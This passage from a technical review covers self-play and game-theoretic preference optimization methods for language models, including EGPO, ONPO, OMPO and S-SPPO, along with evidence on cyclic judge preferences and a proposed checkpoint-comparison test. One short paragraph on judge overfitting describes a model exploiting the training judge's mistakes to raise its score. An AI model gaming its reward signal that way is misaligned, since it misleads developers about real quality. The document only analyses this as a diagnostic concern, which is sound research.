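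A policy can be hard to exploit even when training converges slowly to the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the lowest duality gap reached in T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2) for any δ, compared with a previous best rate of T^(−1/6). Their result covers games in which each player has two options and the equilibrium uses both, with play starting from uniform policies. In some of these games, every policy in those T rounds stays at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium. A developer who wants a policy that is hard to beat may therefore find a good checkpoint long before the last iterate settles, but would have to test the checkpoints against strong opponents to identify it.

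*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends linear rates to a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains a last-iterate error of roughly T^(−1/4) after T rounds for players who see only the payoffs of the options they try. At that rate, halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with 32 times for the A2L reduction.

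### EGPO adds a penalty and a trial step

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply extragradient to the regularized game. The trial step, from π_t to π̂_t, is INPO's exact update. The second step goes back to π_t and repeats the update with win rates against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π̂_t)).

With K responses and a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), the last iterate satisfies

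KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π_τ ‖ π₀)

when the win rates are exact. This rate doesn't depend on how rare a response is at the equilibrium. In the example with τ = 0.1, it guarantees a distance below 0.01 after about 160 updates. That is fewer than the 235 that Liu and colleagues' theorem requires for INPO, but each EGPO update measures win rates twice.

With a million responses, the largest allowed step size would be about 0.0000005, because the proof bounds the effect of the preference matrix by the number of responses. The proof could instead use the matrix's largest entry at that point, which is never above 1. The step size could then be as large as 1/(τ + 3) for any K, and the example would need about 70 updates.

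EGPO can also approximate the minimax winner of the original game. The theorem uses a uniform reference and sets τ to ε/(4 log K), which keeps the bias from the penalty below ε/2. The last iterate then has a duality gap of at most ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηε), ignoring logarithmic factors. The lower bound from 2024 doesn't apply because EGPO's penalty prevents the iterates from staying near the boundary for long.

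For the A, B, C judge and an exploitability of 0.01, the proof's constants give about 20,000 updates. A language model's reference is far from uniform, so log K is replaced by minus the logarithm of the smallest probability that the reference gives to any response, and τ would have to be much smaller.

The theorem allows for noisy win rates. The errors must average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The rate stays the same, but the guaranteed distance no longer falls to zero. It levels off at

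4σ² log(3K)/τ.

If we estimate each win rate in the example from 100 comparisons per response, σ² is 0.0025 and this limit is 0.22 for τ = 0.1. The starting policy is only 0.10 from the equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't show that training brings the policy any closer. With 10,000 comparisons per response, the limit falls to 0.002.

### One gradient step in place of a full minimization

Many preference-training methods define each new policy as the minimizer of a loss, and in practice stop long before reaching it. Zhou and colleagues wanted an update that a single gradient step carries out exactly. They use a variant of the IPO loss with three responses:

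L = E ( log π(y)/π_ref(y) − log π(y′)/π_ref(y′) − [I(y ≻ y″) − I(y′ ≻ y″)]/τ )².

The responses y and y′ come from a uniform distribution, and y″ comes from the opponent. I is 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. EGPO first takes a gradient step from π_t with π_t as the opponent, which gives the trial policy. It then returns to π_t and takes a gradient step with the trial policy as the opponent. If the model stores one score per response and the step size is right, these steps match the EGPO update on average.

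The uniform distribution makes the loss adjust all responses equally. Ordinary Online IPO draws its pairs from the latest policy, so the probability of a response that the policy rarely writes hardly changes. But almost every string drawn uniformly would be meaningless, so for language models Zhou and colleagues sample from the latest model at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely. These samples are more spread out but still far from uniform, so the method no longer matches the theory exactly.

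The EGPO simulations used preference matrices for ten responses, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1. With exact win rates, EGPO's duality gap in the regularized game fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected for a linear rate. Its lead over the other methods was largest at τ = 0.01. Nash-MD levelled off at a higher gap, which is consistent with its bias at a fixed step size, and Online IPO did not converge linearly.

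At higher values of τ, plain mirror descent did about as well as EGPO. Zhou and colleagues find this surprising because mirror descent has only an average-iterate guarantee, and they suggest that EGPO's trial and final policies are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues' linear convergence rate for mirror descent gives a simpler explanation, which is that a strong penalty stops the cycling by itself and leaves the trial step little to correct.

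They also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for ten epochs with each method, using another Gemma model as the judge and τ = 0.1. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, 72.8% for mirror descent and 71.9% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons with Magnetic Preference Optimization, EGPO's two best checkpoints won between 50.6% and 53.1% of the time. Each figure comes from ten responses to each of 100 prompts, so leads this small could be due to chance. EGPO's results with neural policies were also mixed in Tiapkin and colleagues' tests, where its exploitability sometimes rose.

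### ONPO and the faster average

The group behind INPO took the optimistic route in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, ONPO, has no penalty for leaving the original reference policy, so it aims at the minimax winner itself. It keeps two policies. The playing policy, π_t, writes the responses, and an auxiliary policy, π′_t, records the updates:

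1. The judge compares pairs of responses from π_t.
2. An IPO-style loss on these comparisons moves the auxiliary policy from π′_t to π′_{t+1}.
3. The same comparisons, used a second time, move π′_{t+1} one step further to π_{t+1}, the next playing policy.

Both training steps share one set of comparisons, so ONPO needs no more judging than INPO. This is Popov's form of the update, with the third step as the trial step.

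The main theorem concerns the average of the playing policies, whose duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Ordinary multiplicative weights guarantees only 1/√T. The improvement comes from a regret bound with three parts:

regret ≤ D/η + η Σ (prediction error)² − (1/4η) Σ (movement)².

D is the largest possible KL divergence from the initial policy, which equals minus the logarithm of that policy's smallest probability. The prediction error is the largest change in any response's win rate since the previous round, and the movement is the sum of the absolute changes in the learner's probabilities. In self-play the learner is its own opponent, so win rates change only if its probabilities do, and the error never exceeds the movement. For η ≤ ½ the last two sums therefore cancel, apart from the first round, and the regret stays bounded however long training runs.

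The theorem states the bound as 4√D/T, but its proof supports this only for D up to 1. For larger D, the limit on η makes the first term at least 2D, so the bound becomes about 4D/T. The correction hardly matters for three responses, where D is 1.1 with a uniform start. Reaching an average exploitability of 0.01 then takes a little over 200 rounds, compared with about 5,500 under the multiplicative weights bound. If the initial model gives some text a log-probability of −200, D is at least 200 and the corrected bound is at least about 14 times the published one.

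A separate theorem covers the last iterate. If the minimax winner is unique and η is at most 1/8, KL(π* ‖ π_t) shrinks at least as fast as C^(−t) for some constant C above 1. Zhang and colleagues take this result directly from the analysis by Wei and coauthors, so it applies to exact updates in the original game. C depends on the game, and the lower bounds show that it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Zhang and colleagues present the linear rate as an advantage over INPO, whose last-iterate guarantee needs a penalty, but INPO's rate doesn't deteriorate when the equilibrium includes a very rare response.

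The paper has no synthetic experiment, so it doesn't show the predicted convergence in a game with a known solution. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.8% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 35.3% for INPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ONPO reached 48.6% and INPO 44.2%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, INPO was slightly ahead with Llama, at 37.0% to 36.4%.

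Zhang and colleagues say that these results align with the improved bound, but the runs lasted only three rounds for Mistral and five for Llama, and they used a nominal step size of 100, whereas the last-iterate theorem allows 1/8. ONPO also trains for three epochs on each round's data, divided between its two policies. The baselines had the same number of rounds and the same prompts, but they may have trained for a different length of time.

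### OMPO and conversations with several turns

In a conversation, an early answer affects which questions come later, and treating each response separately ignores this effect. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) let two policies hold separate conversations of H turns from the same opening prompt. The judge compares the conversations after every turn, and a policy's payoff is the sum of its H win rates.

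Their optimistic method, OMPO, updates how often the policy reaches each point in a conversation and gives each answer there. The expected payoff is linear in these frequencies, as it is in the probabilities of the one-turn game, so the optimistic argument carries over. With exact updates, OMPO reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium after at most

10H log(1/d)/(βε)

updates, where d is the smallest of these frequencies under the reference policy and β is the step size. Halving ε doubles the number of updates. For the version without optimism, the bound is proportional to H⁴/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number.

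The guarantee applies to the frequencies averaged over all updates. Sampling from these averages has the same effect as picking one round's policy at random and using it for the whole conversation.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions in ten random gridworlds, small artificial environments with up to 100 states and 2 to 10 actions, where they could compute the payoffs exactly. OMPO reached very low exploitability after about 100 updates, while the version without optimism needed about 2,000.

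The difference almost disappeared in language models. After three rounds of training on multi-turn conversations, a Mistral model scored 6.78 out of 10 with OMPO and 6.73 without optimism, up from 6.22 before training. On two mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model averaged 72.8% with OMPO and 72.6% without. OMPO's first round is an ordinary update, so optimism could affect only the last two rounds. The language-model runs also used payoffs estimated from a few sampled answers, whereas the gridworlds used exact payoffs.

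### When the model may answer more than once

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) modify the game so that a model writes k responses and the user picks a favourite. They prove that a suitable policy, sampled k times, wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any model that writes one response. With four responses, it wins at least 80% of the time. The ordinary minimax winner doesn't guarantee this, because it may give the same response every time, in which case the extra samples don't help.

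If the opponent also samples several responses from a fixed policy, finding the best policy becomes a two-player game again. The payoff is no longer linear in each player's probabilities, but each player's problem is still convex. Cai and Zheng prove that self-play can converge in the last iterate. Their results assume a population of people who are each consistent, perhaps with random noise, so the results don't cover the judge in the A, B, C example, whose preferences no such population could produce.

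## Whether preference data and language-model training runs show cycles

Cyclic preferences can stop a training loop from converging, but in practice they matter only if real judges have them and training runs last long enough for the model to cycle. Model judges sometimes give cyclic verdicts. There is much less evidence that a language model has cycled during training, and most published runs are too short to tell.

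### How often verdicts form a cycle

A dataset can reveal a cycle only if it contains at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair. Many large datasets of human preferences don't meet this condition. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three sources into 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. In one source, Chatbot Arena, people compare two answers in each conversation. Another is based on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. Each answer has a single score, so this rule can't produce a cycle even if the voters' preferences contain one.

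Model judges are easier to test because a researcher can have them compare every pair. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o's verdicts were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

A cycle in the verdicts doesn't imply a cycle in the preference matrix, because the matrix contains probabilities and each verdict is a single draw from one of them. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers X to Y 60% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and therefore X to Z 69% of the time. Single verdicts from this judge form a cycle 22% of the time. If the first two probabilities are 90%, the rate falls to 2%. Rates between 5% and 15% could therefore come from a noisy judge with no real cycles. One verdict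 per pair can establish a real cycle only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model can also switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose a model ranks three options X, Y, Z in 60% of samples and Y, Z, X in the rest. X then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y always beats Z, so the majority preferences are consistent. But if the model compares each pair once, in independent samples, its three choices form a cycle 24% of the time. This happens when it compares X with Y using the first ranking and X with Z using the second.

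Position bias is another source of cycles. A judge that always picks the response it sees first will produce a cycle if X appears before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes these cycles. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates and got only limited improvements. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured cycles in the choices of 20 models and found fewer in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant among the remaining 14 models. The study measured the models' own preferences rather than their judgments of response quality, so the trend may not apply to judging.

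Published rates are hard to compare because studies count different things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) records a violation if a judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. If the judge can declare ties, this includes cases where A and C tie, which aren't cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the judge's probabilities to measure both the percentage of cases that violate transitivity and how far each win rate is from the rate that the other two pairs would imply if every response had a single quality score.

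That second measure can be high even if training would settle. If X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time and X beats Z 51% of the time, no set of scores fits the win rates. But X beats both others, so a model that keeps switching to whichever reply does best against its current one ends at X.

The evidence on cyclic preferences cited in this literature is mostly older and comes from other fields. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on human decision-making by May in 1954 and Tversky in 1969, and Munos and colleagues say that researchers have long studied whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Recent measurements of people's preferences between model responses would be more useful. The HelpSteer matrices also can't show whether those preferences are cyclic, because the random choice of attributes helped to create the cycles in the matrices.

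Preference models offer some indirect evidence. If cycles were common in the training data, a model that can represent them should predict preferences better. Huang and colleagues found that adding a cyclic part to a Bradley–Terry model based on Gemma-2B improved its result on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. But the extra flexibility could help for reasons unrelated to cycles, and the gains they highlight are on a category of near-ties, which are not cycles.

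### Why random rankings almost always contain a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how likely a cycle is if people's opinions are random. They consider n responses and at least three labelers, and say that one response beats another if most labelers prefer it. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

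1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses and draws it independently, with all n! rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption "impartial culture".

A short calculation for three labelers shows where the exponential comes from:

1. With three responses, the labelers' rankings can combine in 6³ = 216 ways. Twelve of these give a cycle, so the probability is 1/18, or 5.6%.
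2. Divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three. Under uniform random rankings, the order within one group is independent of the order within the others.
3. The probability that none of the groups has a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3). For 300 responses, this is about 0.3%.

With three responses and a very large number of labelers, the probability of a cycle is about 8.8%. For this case, Liu, Long and colleagues quote a formula from Blin (1973), 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which gives 25%. This is too high because the formula treats comparisons that share a response as independent. If they were independent, a labeler who ranks X above Y would have a one-half chance of also ranking X above Z, but the actual chance is two-thirds.

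The assumption is extreme because it makes every response equally good on average, so a labeler is as likely to rank gibberish first as a correct answer. Liu, Long and colleagues defend it for subjective questions, where age, gender and culture can divide opinion almost evenly. But if more than half of the labelers share one ranking, the majority preferences follow that ranking and there is no cycle, however many responses there are.

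Even when the preference matrix contains a cycle, one response may beat all the others, and the minimax winner is then that response alone rather than a mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, under random rankings, the probability that one response beats all the others also goes to zero, but much more slowly. For n responses, ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks as n^(−1/2) with three labelers, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number from four up. With three labelers, going from 100 responses to 10,000 reduces it only about tenfold. When such a response exists, small-step iterative IPO can converge to it despite the cycles, as it does with response D.

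### Forty-two rounds with a small model

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL in their 42-round experiment. They started from a Qwen2-1.5B model fine-tuned on example conversations and took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They split the prompts into six parts and used one per round, so INPO and COMAL made up to seven passes through the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the results on AlpacaEval prompts.

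The experiment compared iterative IPO, COMAL and two versions of INPO: INPO-Small, with a KL coefficient of 0.002, and INPO-Large, with 0.01. Each checkpoint's score was its average win rate against the best checkpoints of seven methods.

Iterative IPO improved fastest at the start, but after the first pass it began to fall behind and its responses quickly grew longer. INPO-Small made little progress between the second and fourth passes, and both versions of INPO declined after the fifth. COMAL followed the same path as INPO-Small for two passes, then refreshed its reference policy and kept improving until the sixth.

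| COMAL's win rate against | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO-Large | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO-Small | 51.3% | 56.8% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. COMAL's lead over the best INPO-Small checkpoint could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the last checkpoint is larger, mostly because INPO-Small got worse after its best checkpoint. A developer who saved every INPO checkpoint and picked the best one would therefore have given up little performance by not using COMAL.

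The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the reference, because Liu and colleagues raised COMAL's KL coefficient from 0.002 to 0.01 during the run to make training more stable. COMAL may have kept improving because of the shorter steps, the new reference or both. Running INPO-Small with the same change in coefficient and the original reference would help separate the two effects.

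The results for the other methods don't fit a simple explanation based on cycling. In theory, iterative IPO is the method that should spiral, but its win rates against the starting model and two single-round baselines are the same for its best and last checkpoints, which suggests that these were the same checkpoint. It fell behind the others without necessarily getting worse. The clear declines were in INPO, whose fixed reference should prevent cycling if the steps are short enough. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or was overfitting.

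### Comparisons between finished models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize posts and used PaLM 2 Large to compare the summaries. Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 on the initial model beat pure self-play 59.2% of the time. Pure self-play beat a model trained against the fixed initial model 78.9% of the time.

The larger gap can be explained without cycles, since a fixed opponent soon becomes too weak for the model to learn much from. The mixture's advantage over pure self-play is more interesting, because mixing in the initial model is meant to stabilize training. But comparing two finished models can't show whether the self-play model had been cycling or had drifted to a worse policy.

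Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge during training and a separate 27-billion-parameter one for evaluation. Nash Prox beat Online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time (99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 percentage points). They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours.

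Online DPO diverged in the same group's artificial preference games, but in the language-model run it beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time. All three models beat the starting model at least 93% of the time. This suggests that the instability had little effect on the language-model run, or that the run ended too soon for it to appear.

The win rates can also be used to check for cycles among the three finished models. If each model had a single Bradley–Terry score, multiplying Nash Prox's odds against online DPO by online DPO's odds against Online IPO would give Nash Prox's odds against Online IPO. The result corresponds to a win rate of 56.2%, and the observed rate is 56.3%. In the COMAL experiment, the same calculation predicts the win rates among the best checkpoints of the four iterative methods to within about one percentage point.

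Finished models from different methods therefore seem to fit on a single scale. This is weaker evidence against cycles than it looks, because each win rate averages over many prompts. If half the prompts have a cycle in one direction and the other half have the same cycle in reverse, every model ties with every other on average, and a single scale fits perfectly.

### Three rounds of safety training

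Wang and colleagues tested Magnetic Preference Optimization on Gemma-2B. They split a set of safety prompts equally among three rounds, then had GPT-4o compare each round's model with the starting model. They also trained a version without self-play on the same number of prompts.

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
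| Round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so round 3 won about eight more questions than round 2. A separate model that scores harmful content gave similar results across the rounds. But on one of its two datasets, the version without self-play was slightly safer than the round 1 model, so GPT-4o's verdicts may make self-play look more helpful than it is.

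Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent risks overfitting to that opponent, and that self-play is necessary to prevent it. A simpler explanation, which also fits the large share of ties, is that the model may have stopped learning once it could reliably beat the starting model. Either way, the ablation supports refreshing the opponent but doesn't test whether refreshing leads to cycles. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which also makes cycles unlikely there.

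They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on general prompts. Its average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, while its score on one reasoning benchmark fell from 42.3 to 40.9. These benchmarks measure correct answers, so the scores don't show whether one checkpoint's responses beat another's.

### Other reasons for a late decline

Training can go wrong in several ways that look like cycling on a graph of win rates. The most familiar is length bias, where the evaluator favors longer responses. In the second round of the iterative IPO run on Mistral, responses grew longer and the ordinary win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 20.8% to 23.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell. In the third round both rates fell by about one point, so length bias doesn't explain the whole decline.

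A steady increase in response length is also evidence against a completed cycle, because a model that returned to its earlier behaviour would return to its earlier response length too. The growth could still be the first part of a very long cycle.

Judge overfitting means the model learns to exploit the training judge's mistakes, so its score from that judge keeps rising while its score from other judges falls. Judge overfitting can't easily explain INPO's decline in the COMAL experiment, because the same judge supplied the training labels and the final scores. Overfitting to the training prompts is more plausible, since the model saw each one up to seven times and was tested on different prompts.

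A loss of diversity can cause problems even when the judge is accurate. As the model concentrates on one kind of response, its samples become more alike, and the best and worst of five may hardly differ. The judge still has to choose between them, so more of the training pairs reflect noise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, attribute instability in SPPO to a similar problem. They found that PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter model usually used as the judge in SPPO experiments, often gives extreme win rates when comparing responses with almost the same meaning. SPPO then trains the language model to make one response much more likely than the other, so a meaningless difference causes a large update.

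Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks each margin more when the two responses are more similar. If a response wins 90% of the time and the similarity is 0.95, its training target becomes ½ + 0.05 × 0.4 = 52%. An extra term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B over three rounds.

| Benchmark | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
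| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 31.7%, 35.2%, 38.8% | 31.3%, 37.1%, 41.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 31.0%, 30.1%, 29.8% | 30.0%, 30.6%, 31.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell by only 1.2 percentage points, and SPPO improved on AlpacaEval in every round, although Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the Arena-Hard fall a severe performance collapse. The fall on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, comes entirely from the second turn, where the score fell from 7.73 to 7.49 while the first-turn score rose from 8.29 to 8.36. Training on single prompts may have made the model worse at follow-up questions. That explanation would be unrelated to cycles or to PairRM's confidence.

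The results don't establish that overconfidence caused the declines. Shrinking the margins also makes the updates smaller, which alone may explain why S-SPPO is more stable. A run of ordinary SPPO with a smaller step size would test this. Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn, but reported the effect on AlpacaEval, where ordinary SPPO never declined. With a GPT-4-Turbo evaluator, shrinking the margins alone raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, adding only the extra loss term raised it to 45.2%, and doing both raised it to 47.5%.

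S-SPPO would not remove a real cycle, because if A, B and C differ in meaning, it shrinks the margins between them only a little and doesn't change their signs. It could slow the model's movement around the cycle, but we would still need a long run to tell whether the model had stopped moving.

### Playing the checkpoints against each other

A graph of win rates against a fixed opponent can't separate these explanations. A better test is to save the model after every round and compare every checkpoint with every other. The next table shows this comparison for exact iterative IPO in the A, B, C example, with a step size of 1. Each entry is the approximate win rate of the checkpoint in that row against the earlier checkpoint in that column.

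| | against 1 | against 9 | against 18 | against 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 9 | 56% | | | |
| Checkpoint 18 | 49% | 56% | | |
| Checkpoint 27 | 44% | 52% | 56% | |
| Checkpoint 36 | 50% | 40% | 52% | 60% |

Checkpoint 18 beats 9, 27 beats 18, and 36 beats 27, but 9 beats 36 by 60% to 40%. No ranking of the checkpoints fits these results. Other problems would leave different patterns:

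- If the model keeps improving, every later checkpoint beats every earlier one.
- If it peaks and then gets worse, the last checkpoints lose to those near the peak, but a single ranking still fits all the results.
- If it exploits the training judge, later checkpoints win under that judge and lose under an independent one.
- If the judge favors length, the later checkpoints' lead shrinks or disappears in comparisons between responses of similar length.

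Lost diversity doesn't produce a distinctive pattern in such a table, so a developer would have to measure it separately, for example by checking how often several samples for the same prompt are nearly identical.

The test would add about one sixth to the number of comparisons the judge makes, and very little to the work of generating responses. A 42-round run has 861 pairs of checkpoints, so comparing every pair on 805 prompts takes about 693,000 comparisons. Training on 10,000 prompts per round, with ten comparisons for each prompt, already takes about 4.2 million.

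Forty-two checkpoints form 11,480 groups of three. If all the checkpoints were equally strong, chance alone would make about 2,900 of these groups look cyclic. A convincing loop needs a margin well above the sampling error in every comparison, and it should reappear with new prompts.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a real loop. Suppose the A, B, C judge's preferences apply to 5% of prompts and the checkpoints tie on the rest. Checkpoint 9's win rate over checkpoint 36 then falls from 60% to 50.5%, and distinguishing that from a tie takes about 40,000 comparisons. Prompts may also be at different points in their cycles, which brings the average even closer to a tie.

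Looking for cycles in individual prompts first would be a more sensitive test. A researcher could have the judge compare responses to each prompt many times, showing each pair in both orders, and keep the prompts with clear cycles, then sample many responses to those prompts from each checkpoint. For one prompt, 100 independent comparisons between two checkpoints give a standard error of five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence.

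None of the main results from the COMAL, Nash Prox, Magnetic Preference Optimization or S-SPPO experiments includes this full set of comparisons. The COMAL experiment comes closest, but it compares checkpoints with the best models from seven methods, not with each other. The Nash Prox results cover only the final models. The Magnetic Preference Optimization safety comparisons always use the starting model as the opponent, and the S-SPPO results come from standard benchmarks.

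Most of these runs also last only three or four rounds, and Liu and colleagues note that runs as long as theirs are rare. Three or four rounds could reveal a cycle if the model jumped from one extreme to another, as it does under exact DPO with a weak penalty. If the model changed gradually, they would cover only a small part of a cycle like the 36-round one in the A, B, C example.

A 42-round run could therefore be long enough to show a gradual cycle. Liu and colleagues have released their code and trained models. If the release includes checkpoints from enough rounds, other researchers could run the test on those. Otherwise, they could repeat the training and save the checkpoints.
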